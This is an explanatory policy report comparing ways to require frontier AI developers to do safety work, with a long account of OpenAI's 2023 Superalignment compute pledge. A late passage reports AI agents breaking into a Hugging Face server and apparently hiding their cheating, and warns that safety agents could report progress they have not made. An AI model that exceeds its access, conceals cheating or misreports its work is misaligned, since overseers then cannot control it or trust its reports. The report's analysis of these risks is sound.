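# Percentage floors, absolute minimums and outcome requirements for AI safety work

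## Four ways to require safety work

A safety work requirement obliges a company building advanced AI either to put resources into making its systems less likely to cause serious harm or to show that serious harm is already unlikely enough. Proposed requirements take four basic forms. A percentage floor sets the share of a company's research that must go to safety. An absolute minimum requires the same amount from every company. An indexed floor ties the required amount to another number, such as revenue or the measured capability of the company's models. An outcome requirement limits the risk itself and leaves the company to determine how much work it needs to do to stay within the limit.

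The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California law identifies frontier developers by the size of their training runs. The threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that the evaluation nonprofit METR published for laboratory staff.

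### What a developer does with its chips

A frontier developer uses its chips for inference, capability research and safety research. Inference means running models to answer requests from chatbot users and from businesses' software. Capability research makes models stronger, and ranges from small experiments to the long training run behind a new release. Safety research includes testing models for dangerous abilities and building monitors that catch a model misbehaving.

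Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market debut, on October 26. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion, about 27%, and free access to its Claude models took at most another $640 million. By the outlet's estimate, at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The breakdown has no separate line for safety research.

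OpenAI's spending in 2024 followed a similar pattern. The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last amount spread over several years. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI and two much smaller developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent only a small part of their research budgets on the training runs that produced released models. Much of the rest pays for experiments. Companies at the frontier run a great many of these because they have many plausible ideas and cannot tell in advance which will work, so they can nearly always use more chips.

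The three uses compete because they draw on the same compute. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its supply in any given month is more or less fixed, and chip time spent on safety is unavailable for paying customers or the next model. Larger budgets have not ended the shortage. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's count, and its rivals are buying on a similar scale. Safety research usually earns less than inference, which customers pay for, or capability research, which yields the next product. The fear that safety research will therefore lose out on chips motivates all four designs.

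### Research done by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. For example, it can write code, run an experiment, read the result and decide what to try next. Agents already do much of the programming at the leading labs. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's own filing, and code is a poor measure of research progress, but the trend is clear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would lose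 to its rivals without it.

How a company divides its chips matters more as a result. When people did the research, the size of a safety team depended mainly on hiring. Agents run on chips, so chips now supply a growing part of the labor as well as powering the experiments. A company can therefore shift research labor between projects by moving chips, without hiring or firing anyone. A small safety team could grow very quickly this way, or shrink to almost nothing while its human headcount stayed the same.

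Compute and agent labor are nonetheless different quantities, and a rule has to specify which it counts. Agent labor is research work done by agents, counted in tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), agent-hours or completed tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projects that a leading company in 2027 will use only 5 to 10% of its compute to run its research agents, and 35% for the experiments those agents carry out. A 20% floor on agent labor would then reserve just 1 to 2% of the company's compute for safety. The company could meet that floor while giving its safety agents hardly any compute for experiments. The formulas below work for either quantity, but the examples use compute.

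### The four designs as formulas

Let S be safety effort over some period, say a month, and C be capability research over the same period. Research compute, R, is the sum of the two and excludes chips used to serve customers.

A percentage floor is the rule S ≥ aR, where a is a fixed fraction and R, the base, is the total it applies to. Because R = S + C, the rule is equivalent to S ≥ (a / (1 − a)) × C. At 20% the multiplier is 0.2 / 0.8, or one quarter, so a company must do at least one unit of safety work for every four units of capability research. It can comply by doing more safety work or less capability research.

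A percentage floor means little unless the rule says what it is a percentage of. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that developers devote at least 70% of all their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research whose results they publish, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. The safety floor is 25% of all compute, but the same split makes it 83% of research compute (25 parts in 30).

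An absolute minimum requires S ≥ M, where M does not depend on the developer's size. An auditor has to measure only S, whereas a percentage floor also requires measuring capability research. The AI Futures Project lists absolute minimums among the available mechanisms but does not propose a figure.

An indexed floor is the rule S ≥ f(X), where X is an index, such as capability spending, revenue or a capability score, and f is the schedule that converts it into a required amount. A percentage floor is an indexed floor with R as its index and a straight line as its schedule. The separate name is useful because X may have no fixed relation to research compute, and the schedule need not be a straight line. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a little-noticed post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers give 25% of compute to safety by the time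 models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a rising share after that. The ECI is Epoch AI's single score for a model's performance across many benchmarks, and the post puts GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, at 169. The AI Futures Project would also have government adjust its minimums based on measured capabilities, and would start the safety floor at about 5%.

An outcome requirement is the rule that measured risk ≤ r, where r is a ceiling. S does not appear in the formula, so a developer that could meet the ceiling with no safety research would owe none, and one that could not meet it with any amount would have to hold its model back. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a ceiling of 1% per month on existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Several outside assessors would each estimate every company's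 risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average. A developer might argue its side with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The rule refers to measured risk because a regulator can enforce a limit only on the estimate, not on the risk itself.

### Three invented labs

To compare the requirements, suppose a large lab uses 1,000 units of research compute a month, a medium lab 200 and a small lab 20, where a unit is the same amount of chip time at each. Each lab uses as much compute to serve customers as it does for research, so their monthly totals are 2,000, 400 and 40 units. The percentage floor is 20%, the figure OpenAI chose for its 2023 pledge of compute to safety research, and the absolute minimum is 40 units a month.

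| Units per month | Large lab | Medium lab | Small lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, R | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Compute that serves customers | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| Percentage floor, S ≥ 0.2R | 200 | 40 | 4 |
| Absolute minimum, S ≥ 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The minimum as a share of R | 4% | 20% | 200% |

The two rules require the same amount at the medium lab. At the large lab, the minimum is a fifth of what the percentage floor requires. The small lab cannot meet the minimum by rearranging its research, because 40 units would take every chip it has, including those that serve its customers. It would have to shut down its product or find more chips.

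The rules' requirements also diverge as a lab grows. Suppose the medium lab triples its research compute in a year, to 600 units, which is about as fast as OpenAI's budgets have grown recently. The percentage floor rises from 40 units to 120, while the absolute minimum stays at 40, now less than 7% of the lab's research compute.

The amount an indexed floor requires depends on its schedule. If the required share were 20% of research compute for developers below some capability score and 30% above it, and only the large lab had passed that score, the three labs would have to devote 300, 40 and 4 units to safety work. The outcome requirement has no row in the table because it doesn't set an amount. The small lab, if its models are weak, might satisfy the ceiling with a few tests. The large lab might need 100 units or 600, and nobody could work out the number from the rule in advance.

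### What current rules require

Existing laws mostly require developers to publish, test and report. According to Kodama and Chen, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a developer above the computing threshold and with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, and send it regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. An earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, its drafters removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE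 Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The European Union comes closer to regulating effort. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets out steps developers can take to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter; Meta has declined and must show compliance by other means. Signatories evaluate their models, bring in independent evaluators for new ones unless a model is similar in safety to an earlier one, and "resource risk management teams appropriately", in Kodama and Chen's paraphrase. Evaluators should have adequate compute, staff and engineering support. The code sets no amounts for "appropriate"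 or "adequate". It recommends that evaluators get at least twenty business days of access before a model's release, but doesn't specify how much work they should do in that time.

Kodama and Chen record no required share or quantity of compute, staff time or agent labor in either the California law or the European code. Their guide is a summary, so this is good evidence, though not proof, that neither text sets a number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the voluntary policies of twelve developers and identified nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. None of these is an amount of safety effort. In California, SB 53 makes the commitments in a large developer's published framework enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that wrote a percentage into its framework would apparently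 have to honor it.

Congress had passed no federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic's draft bill would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation. It would also let the government block a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This is a kind of outcome limit, but it applies only to imminent disasters. Senate negotiators have also discussed a duty to take reasonable precautions, but Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

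California State Senator Josh Becker's proposed Frontier AI Safety Act would set a percentage floor. Major developers would have to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) does not specify the percentage or how the bill would measure research.

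## What happened to OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

Becker's bill has a voluntary precedent. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later it disbanded the team at the center of that effort, and people who knew the team's work told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI has since said that it is keeping the promise. The two sides disagree about the facts and about what the promise meant, and much of the disagreement over its meaning comes from OpenAI's wording.

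### The terms of July 2023

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then the head of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Sutskever and Leike were to lead a new Superalignment team, which would try to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, within four years. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. It called the new team its chief research bet and expected many other teams to contribute.

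The plan depended more on compute than on staff. The team would build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert, then run it on a very large scale to work out how to align its more capable successors. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), a podcast interview from the same month, Leike said the team had about 20 people and probably wouldn't exceed 100 in four years, because AI would supply most of the labor. He said 20% was large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but that a much larger share would have made people doubt that the company could still train leading models. He thought the pledge was the largest single investment anyone had made in alignment, and plausibly more than all the others combined.

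### A fixed amount written as a percentage

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus everything for which it had placed purchase orders. Later orders didn't count. In the notation of the previous section, a percentage floor is S ≥ aR, where R grows with the company. OpenAI's pledge was S ≥ 0.2B, where B is the compute it had secured by July 2023. Because B is fixed, the pledge was an absolute minimum, and the percentage only set its size.

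The difference grows quickly. If all the secured compute was already running in July 2023, OpenAI gave safety exactly 20% of it every month, and the company's total compute then doubled each year, safety's share of the total after t years would be 20% divided by 2^t. Doubling is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. The last column assumes tripling, which is closer to the recent growth of OpenAI's compute budget in dollars.

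| Time since the pledge | Safety share if total compute doubles yearly | Safety share if total compute triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 20% |
| One year | 10% | 6.7% |
| Two years | 5% | 2.2% |
| Three years | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Counting purchase orders makes OpenAI's pledge look more generous. If a company runs 1,000 units of compute a month and has ordered another 1,000, a pledge of 20% of both comes to 400 units, which is 40% of what it is running on the first day. The share drops below 20% only when compute ordered after the pledge arrives. A company that had already ordered everything it would use for four years would in effect have made a true 20% pledge, but OpenAI had not done so. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, including a recent agreement to buy $250 billion of cloud services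 from Microsoft and a September 2025 deal with the chipmaker Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity.

The pledge's wording drew questions immediately. In the summer of 2023, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked Leike a skeptical listener's question about whether OpenAI could be raising its investment in capabilities much more than its investment in alignment. Leike answered that the pledge should be compared with other investments in alignment, and that by this measure it was much more than a threefold increase. He was also "pretty confident" that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the proportion as new chips came in, Leike said it depended on how things went, since the team might need much less than the pledged amount or a lot more. This is a coherent case for pledging a fixed quantity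 and revising it as researchers learn how much the problem needs, but it relies on the company agreeing when they ask for more.

### Refused requests for chips

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, published in Fortune on May 21, reported that the team's allocation never came close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said the team got its chips through OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could apply for extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the sources said senior staff routinely turned down the team's applications. According to them, Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

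One source said the team never got a clear method for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. These readings differ in total compute as well as timing. Suppose the compute secured in July 2023 could supply 12,000 units of chip time a year. At 20% a year, safety would get 2,400 units a year, or 9,600 in all. At 5% a year, it would get 600 units a year, or 2,400 in all. The third reading also comes to 2,400, but safety could get as little as 120 units in each of the first three years.

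Providing most of the compute later would have made some sense. Leike had told Filan that he hoped to have the automated researcher mostly finished after about three years, and most of the demand for chips would come once it was running. He also admitted that the team still had a lot to learn about using so much compute well. But Kahn's sources said the team asked for more than it got. The team published one notable paper in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said that the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

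The sources disagreed about when the compute shortages began. Five said they got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Staff were angry mainly at the board, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. He had been the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for its chips. The sixth source said the team had been short of compute from its first days. Either way, the team had to compete for compute at each budget round, and its share seems to have depended more on its leaders' influence than on the public promise.

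OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. He wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute". The company then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a safety approach that put much more weight on testing models in development than on theoretical methods for future ones.

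Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and they all seem to have been on the same side of an internal budget dispute. But they agreed on the central fact, and Leike confirmed the shortage under his own name, though he gave no percentage. The sources and Leike were well placed to know what the team had requested and received, but less well placed to know how much compute other teams had spent on alignment, which OpenAI's defense depended on.

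### Which safety work the pledge covered

In July 2024 five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, sent Altman a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) asking whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to give 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was giving. Their question left out the words "secured to date", which were part of the pledge.

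Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports his assurance that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years. Kwon wrote that the company had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it "had secured", which kept the fixed base of 2023, and that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. In the passage on compute, he gave no schedule and did not say how much safety work had received so far. The next day Altman posted a looser version, reproduced by NDTV, in which safety work throughout the company would get "at least 20% of the computing resources". Read literally, that is a running percentage floor, a far larger promise than the one OpenAI had made.

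Critics objected that OpenAI was rewriting history. The 2023 post announced the Superalignment team and mentioned the team and the compute in a single sentence of its opening paragraph, and people inside and outside the company had understood the compute to be for that team. But OpenAI has the stronger case on this narrow point. In the post, OpenAI anticipated work by many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin at the time that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He could imagine his researchers developing a method and another group using most of the chips to scale it up.

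Kwon's reading goes further, however. The 2023 pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Leike told Wiblin that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) and monitoring for abuse belonged with the ChatGPT product, while his own effort addressed problems that did not yet exist. He told Filan that OpenAI already had, by his estimate, more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, making its current models better behaved. If their compute counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could have met part of the pledge, possibly a large part, with work it was doing anyway. The 2023 text doesn't quite rule this out, since OpenAI never wrote that the compute itself had to be additional, but that reading fits badly with Leike's description of the pledge as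 a large increase in alignment spending.

### The New Yorker's figure

In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, they found that the Superalignment team had received only about 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew's summary includes no response from OpenAI to that figure, but it quotes Altman telling the magazine that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The two reporters discuss the investigation in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

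Growth in OpenAI's compute can't explain such a low share. If total compute was doubling yearly, a steady 20% of the July 2023 amount would still have been about 11% of the total when the team closed ten months later, and about 8% if compute was tripling. A schedule of 5% a year would have been 2 to 3%. Only the back-loaded schedule, with 1 or 2% in the early years, matches what the New Yorker reported, and nothing on record shows that OpenAI had adopted one. The comparison is rough, because Tech Brew doesn't specify whether the 1 to 2% is a share of the 2023 compute or of a later total, and the figure leaves out any alignment work by other teams. The reported figure does agree with Kahn's account, although the two investigations may have relied on some of the same people.

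### What the wording left open

None of this proves that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge. A regulator writing a floor would have to settle at least five points that OpenAI left open.

- The base. Leike's definition takes in all of OpenAI's chips, including those that serve customers, and the announcement itself has no definition. For the large lab in the previous section, which splits its compute evenly between customers and research, 20% of everything is 40% of research compute. OpenAI also never specified a unit, and a share of dollars committed to cloud contracts could differ a good deal from a share of chip-hours.
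- The schedule. The four years run until July 2027, so a company that had spent almost nothing on alignment by late 2026 could still claim to be on time. Kwon's phrase "multi-year period" has no end date at all.
- The recipient. OpenAI named a problem to solve and a team to lead the work, but gave no test for deciding which other projects counted. After it disbanded the team, outsiders had no obvious group whose budget they could ask about.
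- The chips. A fifth of a company's chips, if they are its oldest, supply much less than a fifth of its computing power, and the pledge had no rule against filling the quota that way.
- The checking. OpenAI named no auditor and promised no reports on how it divided its compute. The public learned about the shortfall from a departing executive's posts and from anonymous sources, some of whom were risking their shares in the company to talk. When five senators asked for the actual percentage, they didn't get one.

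## The case for a fixed share of compute or agent labor

OpenAI's pledge lost value because its base stayed at the July 2023 amount while the company kept buying chips. A percentage floor takes its share from the compute a developer is using now, so the requirement grows with the developer without a legislature having to revise the figure. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a lab might divide its chips, gives the example that if compute doubles every six months, a steady 5% share supplies twice as much safety compute after half a year.

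Competition also gives developers a reason to skimp on safety. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warned in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that without research breakthroughs, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. A floor set at the same percentage for every developer eases this dilemma. With a 20% floor, the large, medium and small labs from the earlier example can use at most 800, 160 and 16 units a month for capability research, down from 1,000, 200 and 20, so the large lab keeps its fivefold lead over the medium one. A national rule would not bind rivals abroad, but the AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up even if American ones halted, and a floor slows American companies much less than a halt would.

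The group also argues that a compute rule applies equally to every frontier company, so officials couldn't easily use it to punish a company they dislike, as they could by pressuring the people who assess risk. A company could still bribe officials to ignore violations, but the group thinks outsiders would catch this more easily because it's clearer when a company has broken a compute rule.

A share is also a single number that the public can follow, though little such information is available now. In 2025 CBS News asked the labs in its report on Hinton how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a figure. Hinton guessed at a Geneva conference in April 2026 that "maybe one percent" of work on AI went into making it safer, according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026).

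Finally, a regulator can enforce a share without an agreed measure of safety. Bengio and Hinton's paper points out that current tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. To enforce a floor, an auditor has to add up chip time and sort projects into categories, which is hard but doesn't require estimating the chance of a disaster. A floor also supports research that may take years to produce results. The AI Futures Project, which prefers limits on risk in principle, concedes that such limits may give companies too little reason to do long-run safety research, since each assessment covers only the near future.

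A floor can't guarantee that the research succeeds. Bengio and colleagues said they didn't know whether technical work could solve the main problems in time, but they argued that more effort might well help because few people had tried. A floor will appeal much less to someone who thinks the field lacks good ideas rather than resources.

### Who has proposed a share, and how large

In a paper first released in October 2023 and published in final form in Science in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and their coauthors called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. TIME reported that they wanted governments to ensure this. As evidence that safety was neglected, they cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about it. The share applied to budgets rather than compute, and it covered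 a broad range of work, from better oversight of models to reducing bias. They justified the fraction only by calling it comparable to spending on capabilities. They also asked for safety cases, with the burden of proof on developers, so they did not mean the share to replace proof of results.

Hinton has since expressed the figure as a share of computing resources. In June 2024 he said companies should use 20 to 30% of theirs to study how AI might escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). In the 2025 CBS report he said "like a third". By October 2026 he was also calling for something like drug approval, in which a company would have to convince a regulator that its system was safe before releasing it, according to Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’*.

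Bengio's position has changed more. In October 2026, Bengio (2026) used an article in the publication Transformer to urge frontier company employees who put safety first to leave. In November, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026), he called for an urgent stop to the advance toward more capable systems and said that even the safety staff at these companies were in some ways contributing to the danger. That is awkward for the case for a floor, which would support more of those people's work. He left open how governments should slow the companies down.

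The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would start the safety floor near 5% because the group could tolerate developers effectively spending all of that compute on capability research. Regulators would adjust the publication rules until the compute was producing safety progress without much capability progress, and then raise the floor to about 25%. Companies could meet the floor partly by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The 70% minimum for customers keeps revenue coming in and prevents companies from using the rest of their chips for capability research. Even so, the group's projections assume that the safety compute would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on capability research, which doubles the effective amount of capability research compute.

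In November two authors on the group's blog proposed a cap on capability research instead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have companies publish audited reports of how they divide their compute, called verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), and then shift compute away from capability research. In its invented example, a company goes from spending 64% of its compute on capability research and 4% on other research to spending 19% and 11%, which raises other research from about 6% of research compute to 37%. The blog post announcing the plan (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress by AI, by about a year. A cap slows capability research at least as surely as a floor does, but a company could give all the freed compute to customers and none to safety.

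None of these percentages comes from an estimate of how much safety work is necessary. The forum post by ptd bases its 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of capital costs. But plant builders mostly pay those costs to meet safety standards, so the comparison suggests what it might cost to prove results, but is weak evidence of how much research AI developers need to do.

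### The cost of one more unit of capability research

If a developer uses exactly the required share, a, of its research compute for safety, it must add a / (1 − a) units of safety work (the multiplier given earlier) for each extra unit of capability research.

| Floor, as a share of research compute | Extra safety work per extra unit of capability research | Capability research from 100 new units of research compute |
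|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 95 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 80 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 75 |
| One third | 0.50 | 67 |
| 83% | 5.00 | 17 |

The floor therefore works like a tax on capability research, because a developer at the floor must add safety work whenever it expands that research. Under a 20% floor, each new capability experiment requires an additional 25% of its compute for safety work. A developer well above the floor can run its next experiment without adding safety work. Under an absolute minimum, the same is true of any developer that has met the minimum.

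The last row shows the AI Futures Project's full proposal, converted to research compute. Because the group sets its minimums as shares of all compute, the customer minimum increases the compute a developer needs to expand capability research. A developer at both minimums needs 20 more units of compute to add one unit of capability research, because 14 must go to customers and five to safety.

The burden is smaller when safety work also benefits the developer. Suppose each unit of safety work brings benefits worth a fraction v of the resources it uses, perhaps by making a product more reliable. If the floor is a, it adds a net burden of (1 − v) × a / (1 − a) units to each additional unit of capability research. At a 25% floor, a v of one half reduces this burden from a third of a unit to a sixth. Developers will prefer projects with a high v, which include work they would have done anyway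 and work that makes their models stronger.

A floor on research compute also lets the developer decide where the safety compute comes from. Gan starts from a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, so safety has 9% of research compute. To reach a 25% floor, the lab could move 8.75 points from capability research to safety. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes in the baseline, capability research would slow by about 9%. Or the lab could take 11.7 points from customers without slowing capability research. Most supporters of floors want both more safety work and slower capability research, but a floor on research compute alone secures only more safety work. The AI Futures Project's customer minimum rules out taking the compute from customers.

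### How a developer could get around a floor

The obvious way to evade a floor is to relabel capability research as safety research. Much research improves both, so a developer could do this without lying outright. At a 20% floor, each unit of relabeled work would allow four more units of capability research. The AI Futures Project would make developers publish the work they do with safety compute, which would reveal any disguised capability gains to rivals. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure also describe about 30 projects not classified as capability research, which the company would pick at random in proportion to compute. If a tenth of that compute was mislabeled, the sample would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% was mislabeled, the chance would fall to about 45%. In either case, a reader would still have to recognize the mislabeling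 from a short description.

A developer can also move capability work out of the base without using a false label. It could pay another company to generate training data on that company's chips, or train on its customers' conversations and count the chips as customer service. At a 20% floor, every 100 units of capability research that leave the base reduce the required safety work by 25 units. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. Dean and Larsen count outside compute and misclassified capability work among the loopholes that worry them most, partly because a company can fall into them without intending to deceive anyone. They want each disclosure to state that the company is using neither loophole. These fixes are sensible, but each complicates the rule, and simplicity was a large part of the argument for a share.

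The floor could also become a ceiling. A company that would have given safety 30% might cut to 20% and tell critics that it is obeying the law. Supporters can answer that few companies seem to be anywhere near 20%. Hinton guessed 1%, and the New Yorker reported 1 to 2% for OpenAI's Superalignment team. Neither figure measures a whole company's safety effort, but the full amount would have to be at least ten times as large before a company could cut back to a 20% floor. The danger is greater with a 5% starting floor, which some developers may already exceed. Publishing the actual shares would help, since a company could then win credit for giving safety a larger share than its rivals do.

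The last problem is that the easiest way to use up a compute quota is to run something big, such as the same battery of tests many more times. Researchers might learn more from a clever experiment on a small model that uses almost none of the quota. Bengio and colleagues thought some of the problems needed breakthroughs, but a company gets no extra credit for one under a compute floor. The AI Futures Project replies that some safety research does need a great deal of compute, as does monitoring models while they run. Its donation option would also let a company that has run out of good ideas pass its chips to people who have some. For those who mainly want to slow frontier AI development, even wasted safety compute does some good if the company would otherwise have used it for capability research.

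### A share of agent labor

The argument for reserving a fixed share of agent labor for safety is that too few researchers, human or AI, may otherwise work on it. A compute floor wouldn't guarantee enough researchers, because a company could use its whole safety share for monitoring and large test runs and give its safety team very few agents. A 20% floor on agent labor would guarantee the team a fifth of the company's agents, so the minimum number of safety agents would rise whenever the company deployed more agents on capabilities.

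A floor on agent labor would, however, place a much lighter burden on capability research. Under AI 2027's projection, a 20% floor on agent labor could leave safety with 1 to 2% of a leading company's compute, while capability agents and experiments used 39 to 43%. The company would then have to use only 0.03 to 0.05 units of compute on safety for each unit it used on capability research, compared with 0.25 under a 20% compute floor. A rule could require the company to give its safety agents as much experimental compute per agent as its capability agents get, but this would again amount to a floor on research compute.

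Agent labor is easy to log. Dean and Larsen's records of internal model use would include the model, the tokens and the research jobs each agent launched, along with most transcripts. An auditor could therefore read what an agent did, which is rarely possible with a human researcher's work. The AI Futures Project notes that AI auditors could do this and then have their memories wiped to protect company secrets. But tokens are a poor measure of work. A wordy model uses more of them than a concise one for the same result, so a company could fill its quota with little effort. Agents can also switch from a safety task to a capability task in minutes, so work has to be classified by task rather than by team.

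The agents doing the safety work may not be trustworthy. Bengio told CBS News that current training methods produce systems that prefer to cheat and try to hide it. According to Financial Express, the OpenAI agents that broke into a server at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, appeared to work on ways to conceal their cheating. A safety agent with the same habits could report progress it hadn't made, and its hours would still count toward the floor.

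## The case for an absolute minimum, and who would bear it

A 20% floor requires only 4 units of safety work a month from the small lab in the running example. If the large lab cut its research compute from 1,000 units to 100 while still selling access to a dangerous model, its requirement would fall from 200 units to 20. An absolute minimum, S ≥ M, avoids both problems, because a company must do at least M units of safety work however it uses the rest of its chips.

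The main argument for a fixed quantity is that some safety tasks cost about the same at every lab. Finding out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon takes much the same tests whether the developer employs 50 people or 5,000. Audits also include some work that doesn't depend on the developer's size. Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The law in effect sets an absolute minimum, counted in tasks, because a company with $600 million in revenue must have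 the same number of audits as one with $60 billion.

A fixed quantity is also harder to shrink through accounting. A company can reduce its obligation under a percentage floor by moving capability research out of the base, but doing so would not reduce an absolute minimum. An auditor only has to examine the work that the company counts as safety, so the company can keep the rest of its compute budget private. And because the company knows the amount in advance, it can include the chips in the orders it places 12 to 18 months ahead.

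These arguments are strongest for work that each model needs separately, such as testing, because tests of one company's model reveal little about another's. But once a lab publishes a better way to train honest models, every other lab can use it, so forcing the smallest companies to run research programs as big as everyone else's would waste a lot of effort.

### What it costs to test a model

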